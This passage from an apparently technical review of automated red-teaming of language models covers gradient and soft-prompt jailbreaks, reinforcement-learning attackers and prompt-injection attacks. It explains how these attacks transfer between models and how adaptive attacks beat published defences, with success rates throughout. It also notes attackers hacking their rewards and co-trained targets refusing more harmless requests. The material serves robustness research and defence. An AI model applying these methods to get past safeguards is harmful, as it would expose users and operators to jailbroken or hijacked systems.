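Khashabi and colleagues deliberately searched for misleading prompts, starting from the unrelated text. Their experiment therefore shows that such prompts exist near almost any text, but it doesn't measure how often an ordinary search ends at one. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) describes a jailbreak method that isn't meant to disguise its prompts. It starts from the vectors of the harmful request and changes them so little that each remains closest to its original token, so projection returns the original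 request exactly and gives no clue to why the altered version worked.

A tester should therefore send the projected text to the target before interpreting it. If the failure disappears, the text doesn't explain it. Successful prompts from PEZ, GBDA, PGD or GCG pass this check because these methods end with real tokens. Even then, a familiar word in the prompt may be there by accident, and the tester has to remove or replace it to see whether it matters.

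Other ways of interpreting a soft prompt may work better. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, reject token-by-token projection and generate a description from the model's internal representations of the prompt. But a description can be accurate and still have no effect as a prompt, so it needs the same check.

### What success with a soft prompt proves

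Every text prompt is also a possible soft prompt, because a soft prompt can consist of the vectors of real tokens. The best soft prompt of 20 tokens is therefore at least as good as the best 20-token text in the same position, and if it failed, no such text could succeed. This makes soft prompts a useful way to find an upper limit on what a tester could elicit with text, without searching over tokens.

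Nordby uses this to measure how far a model is from some behaviour, as the smallest number of soft tokens that brings the loss below a chosen threshold. A 410-million-parameter model had a loss of 19.8 at repeating one token continuously. One soft token reduced the loss to 0.16, and four reduced it to 0.0003, so the model was very close to this behaviour. On ordinary text similar to its training data, up to 64 soft tokens brought no improvement, as expected for a model already trained to predict such text.

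However, gradient descent may not find the best soft prompt. In the test on ordinary text, soft prompts slightly raised the model's loss, from 2.64 to 2.66, which Nordby attributes to noisy or incomplete training. A failed search is therefore evidence, but not proof, that the behaviour is hard to elicit. The evidence is stronger if several searches with different settings fail.

A successful search is weaker evidence about text prompts. It shows that the target can misbehave when somebody controls its input vectors, which is possible for anyone who downloads an open-weight model but not for a customer who sends text to a hosted one. Nordby assumes that a similar text prompt "often exists" in principle. Bailey et al. (2023) give a reason to doubt this in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, where they found that soft prompts occupy different regions of the vector space from natural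 language. Soft prompts are also unusually powerful. According to *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* (2026), a handful of soft tokens can match full fine-tuning if the model is large enough. Some successes may therefore be better evidence of what fine-tuning could bring out than of what a user could bring out with text.

For a single soft token like Zhang and colleagues', the tester could find out whether any token in the vocabulary works by trying them all. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 128,000, there are about 10¹⁰² possible sequences, which is too many to try. A search can still find one that works, but if it fails, a working sequence may still exist.

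### Gradient search and reinforcement learning

| | Reinforcement-learning attacker | Gradient search for a hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the target | Text outputs are enough | Weights and gradients |
| Signal from a failed attempt | Often none with a yes-or-no reward | A direction of improvement |
| Cost of another prompt | One run of the trained attacker, plus a query to check it | Usually another search |
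| Wording | Usually readable, if a KL penalty or other term keeps it so | Often garbled |
| Use on other models | The tester can send the prompts as they are | The same, but garbled prompts often stop working |
| Result of one run | A generator of prompts | Usually one prompt |

The two methods' computing requirements are hard to compare directly. A common GCG configuration tests 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 candidates for one prompt. Yin and colleagues trained a whole attacker with 15,000 queries. But each GCG test only computes the probability of a short, fixed answer, and the tester can run many at once on local hardware. A reinforcement-learning query needs a complete reply and a judge's score. Gradient search makes most sense for a few difficult goals on an open model, particularly if a reinforcement-learning attacker's first thousand prompts would all fail. If there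 are many goals, or the target's interface accepts only text, it makes more sense to train an attacker.

A gradient search can also optimise one suffix for several requests at once, which reduces the computation needed per request. The result is still a single string, whereas an RL attacker can adapt its wording to each goal.

GBDA is the exception, as it learns a distribution that the tester can sample. In a 2021 test, GBDA optimised the distribution for each news article on GPT-2, then sampled it to attack a different model that sorted the articles by topic. The classifier's accuracy fell from 95.1% to 8.8%, after an average of 107 queries per article. The sampling stage needed only the classifier's answers. However, the method made small changes to existing texts instead of writing requests to a chat model.

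The distribution is much more limited than a language model's, because GBDA chooses each token independently. Suppose two ten-token prompts both work and differ at every position. If GBDA gives each prompt's tokens a probability of one half, a sample matches one of the two prompts with probability 2 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.2%. Nearly all samples mix the two, and most mixtures probably fail. GBDA therefore does better by concentrating on one prompt and its close variants. A language model can write each prompt half the time, because it chooses each token based on the ones before it.

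Soft prompts can't be moved between models whose vectors differ in size or meaning, but their hard versions can, and sometimes remain useful. With a prompt PEZ found on GPT-2 Large, a 6.7-billion-parameter model classified sentiment correctly 72.4% of the time, compared with 58.7% without it. Adding a small penalty for unnatural wording slightly improved the average results on all four models Wen and colleagues tried, but the differences were within the margin of error.

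### Turning gradient results into readable prompts

A language model can sometimes recover an idea from a prompt that people can't read, and *LARGO* (2025) uses the target model to do this. The program optimises a soft suffix, gets the target to summarise it in words, and converts the words back into vectors as the starting point for the next round. It stops when the target begins to comply with the request. The summary does not have to match the soft suffix faithfully, because each round ends by testing the words' effect.

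*Deciphering the Chaos* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to rewrite garbled prompts produced by a version of GCG. Some of the garbled prompts contained recognisable fragments, such as instructions about style, and the target's replies followed them. The language model interprets these fragments and writes a fluent prompt with the same apparent meaning. Average perplexity fell from about 2,000 to 14, so a filter for unnatural text would be much less likely to catch the new prompts. Against several GPT models of the time, the rewritten prompts raised the success rate by up to 45.5 percentage points over the garbled ones. But each garbled prompt had ten rewritten versions, so the extra tries may account for some of that gain. The language model may also have added ideas that were not in the garbled prompts. A fair test would give it the same number of tries without showing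 it the garbled suffix.

### A reinforcement-learning objective for gradient attacks

Most gradient attacks try to make the target begin with a fixed phrase of agreement, but that doesn't guarantee a harmful reply. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, give an example where GCG raised the chance of the desired opening above 60% and still got a useless answer. They instead maximise the average score that a judge gives to the target's full replies, using the gradient

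∇_X E[r(y, X)] ≈ E[r(y, X) ∇_X log p(y | X)],

where X is the prompt in numerical form and y is a reply from the target. This is the score-function gradient again, but with the target in the attacker's place, so computing it requires the target's weights.

Each step uses up to four replies: the fixed opening or another promising reply, a random sample, the target's most likely reply, and the most likely harmful reply found so far. The program weights each reply by its reward minus a baseline, which is the average reward of the other replies. If one of four replies is harmful and gets a reward of 1 while the rest get 0, its weight is +1 and each of the others has a weight of −1/3. If all four are harmless, the weights would be zero, as in a GRPO group without a success. The program avoids this by adding a small constant to the baseline, which moves the search away from all four replies.

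The table compares the two objectives in GCG and PGD on 200 harmful requests, with one prompt and one reply per request.

| Target | GCG, fixed opening | GCG, judge's score | PGD, fixed opening | PGD, judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |

The same judge guided GCG and scored its final results, so GCG may have exploited some of the judge's errors. PGD used a different judge during the search and still improved on every target, so such errors probably don't explain the whole gain.

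Against Llama 3 with circuit breakers, the new objective raised GCG's success rate from 2% to 23%. The 50% rate in the paper's abstract covers only requests on which the attack had already succeeded against the undefended model, and the search started from the harmful replies obtained from that model. The target's first harmful reply is hard to find with this method, as it is with an attacker trained by GRPO.

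Much of the improvement seems to come from the new objective, because even random token changes selected with it beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin. Selecting them still requires the probabilities that the target gives to particular replies.

Gradient attacks have kept improving since. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents wrote and tested new attack algorithms, starting from a library of 33 earlier methods that included GBDA, PGD and GCG. The best new algorithm made the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign output a particular word in every test case, while the best earlier method succeeded in 82% of cases, even after automatic tuning. Most of the progress came from recombining and tuning old techniques. A better optimiser could not have raised the success rate on this task, though forcing one harmless word is easier to score than eliciting a detailed harmful answer.

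## Reusing an attacker on other models, new goals and in safety training

Training an attacker can take tens of thousands of queries, which is easier to justify if the attacker is still useful afterwards. A tester may want to use it on a different model, give it a goal it wasn't trained on, or train a model to be safer with its prompts.

### Why prompts transfer between models

A prompt that works on one model may work on another if it exploits something the two have in common. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) attributes this to similarities in the models' internal representations. Prompts also tend to transfer better from more robust models to less robust ones than the other way around. Suppose model A resists three of ten tricks, and model B resists the same three and five more. Both tricks that work on B also work on A, but only two of the seven that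 work on A also work on B.

An attacker that trained on A and used all seven tricks equally often would succeed on B with 29% of its prompts, and about 97% of the time within ten tries. An attacker that had collapsed to one trick would have a two-in-seven chance of always succeeding on B, and otherwise would never succeed. Mode collapse can therefore prevent transfer even if it doesn't reduce the attacker's success on A.

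Injections that people wrote for a public competition show the same asymmetry. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) resent successful injections to other models. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time, depending on the receiving model. Those that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, a much more vulnerable model, succeeded 25–64% of the time on other vulnerable models but never on Opus 4.5. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), which finds conversation templates by evolutionary search, reports a similar result. Templates found on a 70-billion-parameter model succeeded 92% of the time within four tries on an 8-billion-parameter one, but templates from other models did much worse on a 120-billion-parameter target.

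Some of the drop in success would occur even on the original model. A prompt that works 30% of the time can enter the collection after one lucky try, and will then succeed on only 30% of resends. In the competition, the rerun success rate was at least 50% for the Claude and GPT families. The drop should be measured from that rerun rate instead of from 100%.

Real models' weaknesses also overlap less neatly than those of A and B. In *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), He, Wen and colleagues trained conversational attackers against two open models. Attacks on Qwen2.5-7B could recover from a refusal in the first two turns, but attacks on gpt-oss-20b rarely could, so the attacker had to open more cautiously. An attacker trained against Qwen would probably fail in many conversations with gpt-oss by provoking an early refusal. OpenAI trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen models and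 tried the attacks it had found for each model on the other eight. Many worked on only some of the models, because the attacker had learned to tailor its attacks.

### Drawing new prompts from the same attacker

A tester can have the unchanged attacker write new prompts for the new target instead of resending old ones. *Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did this with a 4-billion-parameter prompt-injection attacker last trained against GPT-5.6-Terra. The tests used AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 injection cases in shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks.

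| Target | Success per try | Success within 10 tries | Change from Terra, within 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra (training target) | 18.3% | 45.0% | |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 71.4% | 95.4% | +50.4 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B-SecOPD | 49.0% | 87.1% | +42.1 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 21.4% | 47.3% | +2.3 |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | 14.2% | 35.5% | −9.5 |
| GLM-5.3-flash | 7.7% | 22.3% | −22.7 |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 6.6% | 21.8% | −23.2 |

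Before training, the same model's success rate within ten tries was at most 0.2% on each of the six new targets, so nearly all of the trained attacker's success comes from the training. But the averages include the GitHub tasks the attacker trained on. Against GPT-6-Luna, it succeeded within ten tries on 80% of the GitHub cases but only 15% of the shopping cases.

The jailbreak attacker that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained against GPT-4.1 also transferred well to other models. With one message, the 14-billion-parameter attacker achieved 79.5% of the goals in HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, on GPT-4.1. It achieved 68.5% on Gemma 2 9B, 67.5% on Phi-4-mini and 61.0% on Llama 3.1 8B, a drop of 11 to 18.5 points. In conversation, it achieved 91.0% on GPT-4.1 and 82.0% to 88.5% on the other three, a drop of 2.5 to 9 points. The smaller drop makes sense because in conversation the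 attacker can adjust to the new target's replies. But the team did not test the untrained attacker on the three smaller models, so it is unknown how much the training contributed to those results.

Success can also rise because the new target is easier to attack. The attacker that Du and colleagues trained on Llama 2 achieved 41.4% of goals within ten tries on Llama 2 and 66.3% on GPT-4o, according to a keyword judge.

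It is more informative to compare a transferred attacker with one trained on the new target. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) does this for a simple policy that learns which attack instructions to combine. Against Mistral 7B, a policy trained on Llama 3 70B succeeded on 31.2% of tries, compared with 36.3% for one trained on Mistral, so the transferred policy achieved 86% of the other's success rate. In another setting, it achieved 98%. A policy that only chooses among instructions has less opportunity to pick up one target's quirks than a language model that writes the whole prompt.

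Training against several targets seems to help an attacker work on other models. OpenAI found that attackers trained against a fixed target did well on that target but worse on others, and were more likely to collapse to a few strategies. Even self-play with a single defender often caused collapse, while a varied group of defenders pushed the attacker to look for each one's weakness. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) attributes the strong transfer of Jailbreak-R1, another trained attacker, to its training across diverse targets.

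### Continuing to train on the new target

An attacker that transfers weakly may still be a good starting point. Yin and colleagues continued training the Terra attacker against Muse-Spark-1.2, using only the GitHub tasks. Its success rate over the whole benchmark rose from 14.2% to 61.9% per try, and from 35.5% to 82.3% within ten tries. Before this further training, the attacker's per-try success rate on Muse-Spark-1.2 was therefore only 23% of what it was afterwards.

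The extra training worked because the attacker already had some successes to learn from. Before that training, 23.1% of its prompts succeeded on the GitHub tasks, while none of the untrained model's did. If the attacker's successes had been evenly spread, about 98% of groups of 16 prompts would have contained at least one.

A weak target may not provide such a start. Yin and colleagues trained attackers through different sequences of targets, each stage starting from the attacker that the last one had produced:

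| Training sequence | Final target | Success within 10 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Luna only | GPT-5.6-Luna | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, then Luna | GPT-5.6-Luna | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna | GPT-5.6-Luna | 87.5% |
| Terra only | GPT-5.6-Terra | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano, then Terra | GPT-5.6-Terra | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, then Terra | GPT-5.6-Terra | 45.0% |

An attacker can do very well against GPT-4o-mini with prompts that almost always fail against Luna, so the next training stage has almost no successes to reinforce. The team therefore recommends a quick check before each stage, in which the tester freezes the attacker, tries it on candidate targets, and picks the most robust one on which it sometimes succeeds.

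### Goals that training never included

Padmakumar and colleagues, at NVIDIA, tested whether an attacker can pursue a new goal from a description alone. Most of the 15 training goals concern offensive language, such as insults, threats and slurs. The six test goals all concern code or computer output. They include writing malware, exploiting a template engine, emitting control codes that can interfere with a user's terminal, and importing software packages that don't exist.

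The procedure has three steps:

1. A 235-billion-parameter model reads a short description of the goal. It writes specific examples of the goal, ways to disguise a request, and a rubric of five yes-or-no questions.
2. A template combines the goal with one example and one disguise to make an instruction for the attacker.
3. The attacker, Qwen3-8B, writes a prompt for the target, and GRPO updates the attacker with a reward of 1 for a success under the rubric, 0 for a failure and −0.2 for malformed output.

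For a new goal, the tester repeats the first two steps and runs the attacker without further training. The team used 36,220 instructions for training and 29,400 for the unseen goals. They scored those goals with the held-out garak detectors. They tested the attacker against Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 12B.

| Attacker | Success on training goals, per prompt | Success on unseen goals, per prompt |
|---|---|---|
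| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 33.9% | 20.9% |
| Trained against Gemma 3 12B (best in validation) | 85% | 29.4% |
| Best attacker trained against Qwen3-8B | Not given | 37.8% |

Training added 51 percentage points on familiar goals but only 8.5 on unseen ones, though the two gains are hard to compare exactly because they come from different judges. The 37.8% is less useful as a forecast because validation on the training goals had favoured the other attacker, and a tester with a truly new goal would have no unseen-goal results to show that the other attacker was the wrong choice.

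Much of the method's generality comes from the large model that writes the instructions. When given a concrete example and a disguise, the untrained attacker achieved about 70% of the trained attacker's success rate on unseen goals. Three passes over the data gave the best results on the training goals, but success on some unseen goals peaked earlier, which suggests that the attacker was overfitting.

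On some unseen goals, both the trained and the untrained attackers scored zero. The attackers' instructions had drifted from the original goal and no longer matched what the detector checked for. For example, some instructions for leaking data through an image link did not make clear that the reply had to contain an image. Rewriting the instructions might have helped more than further training.

The malware detector only checks whether the reply contains code, and it missed some code in languages it didn't recognise. When the team used this detector directly as the reward in an earlier experiment, the attacker learned to ask vaguely for a "script for security purposes", which often produced harmless code that counted as a success. The team found no significant reward hacking when it used many goals and separate rubrics.

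They also tried rewarding prompts that differed from the untrained attacker's. In one configuration, this increased both variety and success on unseen goals, with a small loss on the training goals. Training collapsed when they added the reward to the configuration that had worked best without it.

Yin and colleagues' attackers also succeeded less often on new tasks, even against the same target. On Terra, the attacker succeeded within ten tries on 58.3% of the GitHub cases, 45.0% of the daily-life cases and 31.7% of the shopping cases. On AgentDojo, which it had never seen, it succeeded on 29.9%, while the untrained model never succeeded.

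### Using the attacks as training data

A developer can use a trained attacker to make the target safer by repeating this cycle:

1. Sample prompts from the attacker and keep those that make the target fail.
2. Pair each prompt with a good response. For a jailbreak, this might be a refusal. For a prompt injection, it is the user's task, completed as if the planted instruction weren't there.
3. Retrain the target on these pairs, mixed with harmless requests so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything.
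4. Train the attacker against the new target, and start again.

With reinforcement learning, the target produces its own responses and training rewards the ones that resist the attack, so nobody has to write good responses for it. OpenAI also rewards the target for completing the user's original task.

Freezing the attacker saves computation but seems to produce a weaker defence. OpenAI compared targets trained against a frozen attacker, a frozen attacker that could query the target and revise its attacks, and an attacker that trained alongside the target. Joint training improved robustness fastest and furthest on held-out tests of direct prompt injection. As the two models trained, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the target learned to resist a strategy, then recovered when the attacker found another. Active Attacks repeats a similar cycle.

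### Training attacker and target together

Bullwinkel and colleagues start co-training with an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B target and an attacker that has already learned to succeed with single messages. They update the attacker for ten steps, then the target for ten steps, freezing the other model each time, and keep alternating for up to 500 steps.

In the target's turn, half of the requests are attacks and half are harmless. For an attack, the target earns 1 minus the attacker's harm score. For a harmless request, a judge scores the reply from 0 to 10 on how well it fits the request (a) and how detailed it is (d), and the target earns a × d / 100. A target that refused everything would earn the full reward on attacks but nothing on harmless requests. The reward drops to zero if the target answers an English request mostly in a non-Latin script, because such a reply might otherwise fool the judge.

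The table shows results on four sets of adversarial prompts and two sets of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. AdvGame is an earlier co-training method that learns from pairs of better and worse responses.

| Test | Original target | Co-trained with 7B attacker | Co-trained with 14B attacker | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, harmful replies | 18.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak, harmful replies | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% | 8.5% |
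| DAN, harmful replies | 39.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% | 10.3% |
| WildGuardTest, harmful replies | 23.7% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| WildJailbreak, harmless requests answered | 99.2% | 95.6% | 88.8% | 94.4% |
| XSTest, harmless requests answered | 95.6% | 95.6% | 93.6% | 81.2% |

The larger attacker produced a safer target, but one that needlessly refused more requests. On WildJailbreak's harmless requests, its refusal rate rose from 0.8% to 11.2%, compared with 4.4% for the target trained with the smaller attacker. On XSTest, both targets did much better than AdvGame. General ability hardly changed, with scores on the knowledge test MMLU falling from 73.5% to 73.3%.

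Starting with a trained attacker may also matter. When the team started with an untrained one, the average rate of harmful replies on WildJailbreak was 32.1%, compared with 21.8% for the full method. They explain that refusing weak attacks is easier than discovering strong ones, so the target soon resists every attack and stops learning. However, the team ran each version only three times, and the standard deviation with the untrained attacker was 17 points.

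The attacker's narrow range of prompts may limit what the target learns. In separate runs against GPT-4.1, the trained attacker almost always presented a harmful request as research for a thriller or crime novel. A bonus for randomness in the first few tokens reduced Self-BLEU from 0.42 to 0.30 and slightly increased embedding distance, from 0.30 to 0.34, but lowered success from 83.9% to 73.4%. The new prompts also mentioned documentaries and training courses, but the approach was much the same. A stronger bonus made the output incoherent. The attacks in Tava's later runs also became less varied.

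Co-training with the 14-billion-parameter attacker cut harmful replies by about three quarters on HarmBench but only two fifths on DAN, a collection of jailbreaks that tell the model to ignore its rules. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that the result on DAN was weaker because the attacker used few strategies. This is plausible, but testing it would require co-training with a more varied attacker, which they did not do. They stopped training once the attacker's reward levelled off, because further training risked fitting the target to those few strategies.

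### Why a fixed set of prompts ages

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 prompts from an attacker and 400 succeed. The developer trains the target to refuse those 400, and their success rate falls to 1%. The target may have learned to recognise the underlying tricks, or it may have memorised the 400 prompts. We would expect a low rate in either case, so prompts used for training no longer measure robustness.

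New prompts from the same attacker are a better test, but if the attacker has collapsed, they will closely resemble the old ones. A target can refuse them all and still fail on a more varied attacker's prompts, as in Yun and colleagues' experiments.

The tester should therefore retrain the attacker against the updated target, with at least as many queries as before. This estimates what an adversary who adapts to the new defence could achieve. A low success rate can also mean that the attacker's training failed, as it did for the attackers that started directly on Terra and scored 0%. A warm start makes this failure less likely.

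The tester also needs an attacker that played no part in training the target, preferably one with a different base model and training method. It can reveal failures that the original attacker's usual strategies miss. Reporting results for both this held-out attacker and the retrained one is safer than relying on either alone, because the retrained attacker may repeat its old strategies and the held-out attacker may be weak.

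Yin and colleagues' results on Muse-Spark-1.3 show how a second attacker helps in judging whether a new version is more robust. Meta had reported that this version resists prompt injection better than version 1.2. The attacker trained on version 1.2 succeeded on 61.9% of tries there and 45.4% on version 1.3, but the drop may only mean that its prompts suited the old version. The Terra attacker, which had trained on neither version, also had a lower success rate on version 1.3, 6.7% compared with 14.2%, so at least some of the improvement is probably real. Nobody retrained an attacker on version 1.3, so it is unknown how much of the lost success retraining could recover.

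OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on some of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on others. It used the weaker half of a set of attacks for training and the stronger half for testing. It also held out one dataset from each domain, and all of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and 89% in the best case.

In another exercise, GPT-Red's average success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%. GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 while writing its attacks, but it had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 had been trained on GPT-Red's attacks. The exercise therefore did not test GPT-5.6 against a retrained attacker or a held-out one. GPT-5.6 also resisted every human attack from the public competition, but those attacks were fixed texts written against other models, and such texts often fail on a more robust model.

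Yin and colleagues' attacker is closer to the test a developer needs, because it had no part in GPT-5.6's training and trained against the finished model. It succeeded on 18.3% of tries against the Terra version and 69.6% against Luna. These rates aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's 4%, because the benchmark was different and the models used less reasoning, but they show that GPT-5.6 was still vulnerable to an attacker with only 4 billion parameters.

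## Results against defended and deployed systems

Developers often test a defence with a fixed list of known attacks and report that almost none of them work. An attacker that adapts to the defence is a harder test. Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

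### Twelve published defences

The team chose from four kinds of attack: reinforcement learning, GCG (a gradient-based search), an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites earlier attempts, and a public competition for human attackers. They tested each defence with the attacks they expected to work best, and they report reinforcement-learning results for four defences.

Their attacker started as a closed-source language model with no safety training. The procedure had four steps:

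1. The attacker gets the methodology section of the paper that introduced the defence, and writes an attack for one goal.
2. The defended system replies, and a scoring function written for that defence rates the result.
3. The attacker reads the reply and the score and tries again, for five rounds in all. The best of the five scores counts.
4. GRPO updates the attacker's weights by comparing sessions of this kind. Each goal gets 32 sessions.

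| Defence | How it works | What the attacker's score measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Adds an optimised instruction to the prompt | Perplexity on a harmful answer, plus a harm classifier's score | 98% success on HarmBench |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | The same | 100% success on HarmBench |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in its data | Perplexity on the chosen phrase | Success in every case |
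| Data Sentinel | Tests whether a document distracts a second model from repeating a secret key | Perplexity on the chosen answer, plus 1.5 times the perplexity on the key | Bypassed in every case |

Each goal got 160 attempts (32 sessions of five), so these results don't show how often a single prompt works. All four scores used the target's output probabilities, so an outside attacker who sees only text might do worse. The team's hand checks matter most for StruQ, because the attacker had at one point hacked its reward there.

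GCG succeeded 96% of the time against RPO, the only defence the team tried it on. Reinforcement learning's two-point lead is too small to show that it is the better method. The evolutionary search did about as well on other defences. On three of the four models tried, it succeeded at least 95% of the time against Spotlighting, which marks out trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time. The evolutionary search also beat three of four filters more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. The team doesn't report running both the evolutionary search and reinforcement learning on the same defence, so their results don't show which is better.

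The results against Data Sentinel show why the length of training matters. The attacker had to get past the detector and also switch the target from one task to another, such as from judging a text's sentiment to spotting spam. At first the system rejected every attempt and all the scores were low. Midway through training, the attacker found a few attempts that partly worked and quickly refined them. By the end, the target did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence. A tester who had stopped early in the run would have called the defence robust. Against the other defences, the score rose more gradually.

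The team did not test one family of defences, in which an agent commits to a sequence of actions before it reads any untrusted text. A planted instruction can't add an action to that sequence, so the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Such agents can't handle tasks where the next step depends on what they read. The high success rates above therefore apply to defences that rely on a model to recognise or resist an attack, and are little evidence about defences that restrict what the agent can do.

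### Comparisons with human attackers

More than 500 people entered the competition, which offered $20,000 in prizes. On 29 scenarios that both people and the evolutionary search attacked, the search succeeded in 69% and the people as a group succeeded in 100%. This comparison did not include the reinforcement-learning attacker.

The result depends on treating the whole group as one attacker. Up to 500 people tried each scenario, while the search had one run of at most 800 queries. Nasr and colleagues expect that several runs would have helped the search. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

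Success rates per submission are even harder to interpret. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 23.8% with the PromptGuard filter in place. The filter probably did not make the model easier to attack. Competitors earned more points for shorter attacks, so many probably resubmitted shorter versions of working attacks, each of which counted as another success.

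OpenAI compared its trained attacker, GPT-Red, with human attackers on scenarios it rebuilt from a public prompt-injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. It reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and people in 13%. However, the accompanying paper describes the same comparison in terms of average attack success rate. If 13% is an average over individual human attacks, people as a group may have broken many more scenarios. For example, if twenty people each had an independent 13% chance of breaking a scenario, at least one would succeed 94% of the time.

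GPT-Red could also test its attacks on GPT-5.1 before submitting one. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people without that access, and considerably better with it. GPT-Red's lead therefore comes partly from practice on the target and partly from training. OpenAI warns that people may think of scenarios and kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

### AutoInject and its baselines

In *Learning to Inject*, Chen and colleagues compared their attacker, AutoInject, with AgentDojo's handwritten templates and with a simple search. The search keeps the best text so far, randomly changes 30% of its tokens, and keeps the new version if it scores higher. The search used the same reward and budget as AutoInject, up to 260 queries for each pair of user task and injected goal. The table shows the share of pairs on which each attack succeeded.

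| Target | Best template | Random changes | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 34.0% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.9% | 45.8% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 20.5% | 45.0% | 48.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.0% | 34.0% | 39.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (banking tasks only) | 5.7% | 7.6% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 1.6% | 4.8% | 11.5% |

The templates are fixed texts, while random changes and AutoInject allow repeated attempts. On GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash, random changes account for more than 80% of AutoInject's lead over the best template. On the other three targets they account for a third or less, so the learned attacker contributed more of the lead.

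The team also tested the attacker with its weights frozen, keeping only its best samples and omitting the comparison score that normally guides training. This is close to a test of reinforcement learning against rejection sampling, although it counts broken cases rather than distinct failures. On the banking tasks, the frozen attacker succeeded in 90.5% of cases against GPT-4.1-nano, compared with 97.7% for the full method. Against GPT-5-nano, the figures were 17.4% and 36.6%. Adding only the comparison score raised the frozen attacker's success rate against GPT-5-nano from 17.4% to 19.4%, and training without that score raised it to 25.0%. Training and the comparison score together added more than the sum of their separate gains.

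Reinforcement learning did not always beat evolutionary search. A search modelled on that of Nasr and colleagues tied with AutoInject on Gemma 3 4B, at 35.0%. On Qwen3-4B the search reached 40.0%, 2.5 points behind AutoInject, a gap of two pairs out of 80. AutoInject led by 36.6% to 13.9% on GPT-5-nano's banking tasks. But to match AutoInject's resources, the team had a 1.5-billion-parameter model write the search's attacks, where Nasr and colleagues had used Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also cut the search's budget from 800 queries to 260 and hid the target's replies from it. The comparison is fair to the two algorithms, but it doesn't show that AutoInject beats the strongest available search.

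Results on the 70-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign show how large that difference can be. The team chose 32 of AgentDojo's hardest pairs. The best template succeeded on one and AutoInject on seven (21.9%). The original evolutionary search had succeeded 96% of the time against the same model, on tasks not selected for difficulty.

AutoInject also did worse in one transfer test than RL-Hammer, the attacker from *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025). Both had trained against GPT-5-nano, and the team tried them on eight pairs from all four kinds of AgentDojo task. Against GPT-5-nano, RL-Hammer succeeded on 25% of the pairs and AutoInject on 10%. RL-Hammer's only successes were the two banking pairs, which resembled its training tasks. AutoInject had the higher success rate on the four other models, including GPT-4o-mini (48.3% to 25.0%), but eight pairs are too few to show which attacker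 is better.

In one of the team's more surprising results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 98.5% of users' tasks under attack, compared with 75.0% without an attack. The team attributes the increase to the attacker's reward, which includes a bonus when the user's task succeeds. But a task counts as completed under attack if the agent completes both it and the injected goal in any one of up to 260 attempts, so repetition alone would raise the figure.

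### A small attacker trained on a stand-in

An unrelated team, also Chen and colleagues, tested a much smaller attacker in *RL-ATTACK*. The attacker is a version of BERT, an older language model, and training changes only about 0.6 million of its 109.5 million parameters. It replaces a few tokens in a harmful request. It was trained only on a safety classifier, so the table shows how well its attacks carried over to models it had never queried. The figures are the share of requests that drew a response the judge classified as unsafe.

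| Target | Judge | Untrained | Trained | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Llama Guard 4 | 13.0% | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | OpenAI Moderation | 14.7% | 19.0% | 12.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama Guard 4 | 84.5% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | OpenAI Moderation | 38.5% | 58.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Llama Guard 4 | 2.3% | 7.4% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | OpenAI Moderation | 15.6% | 16.0% | 3.0% |

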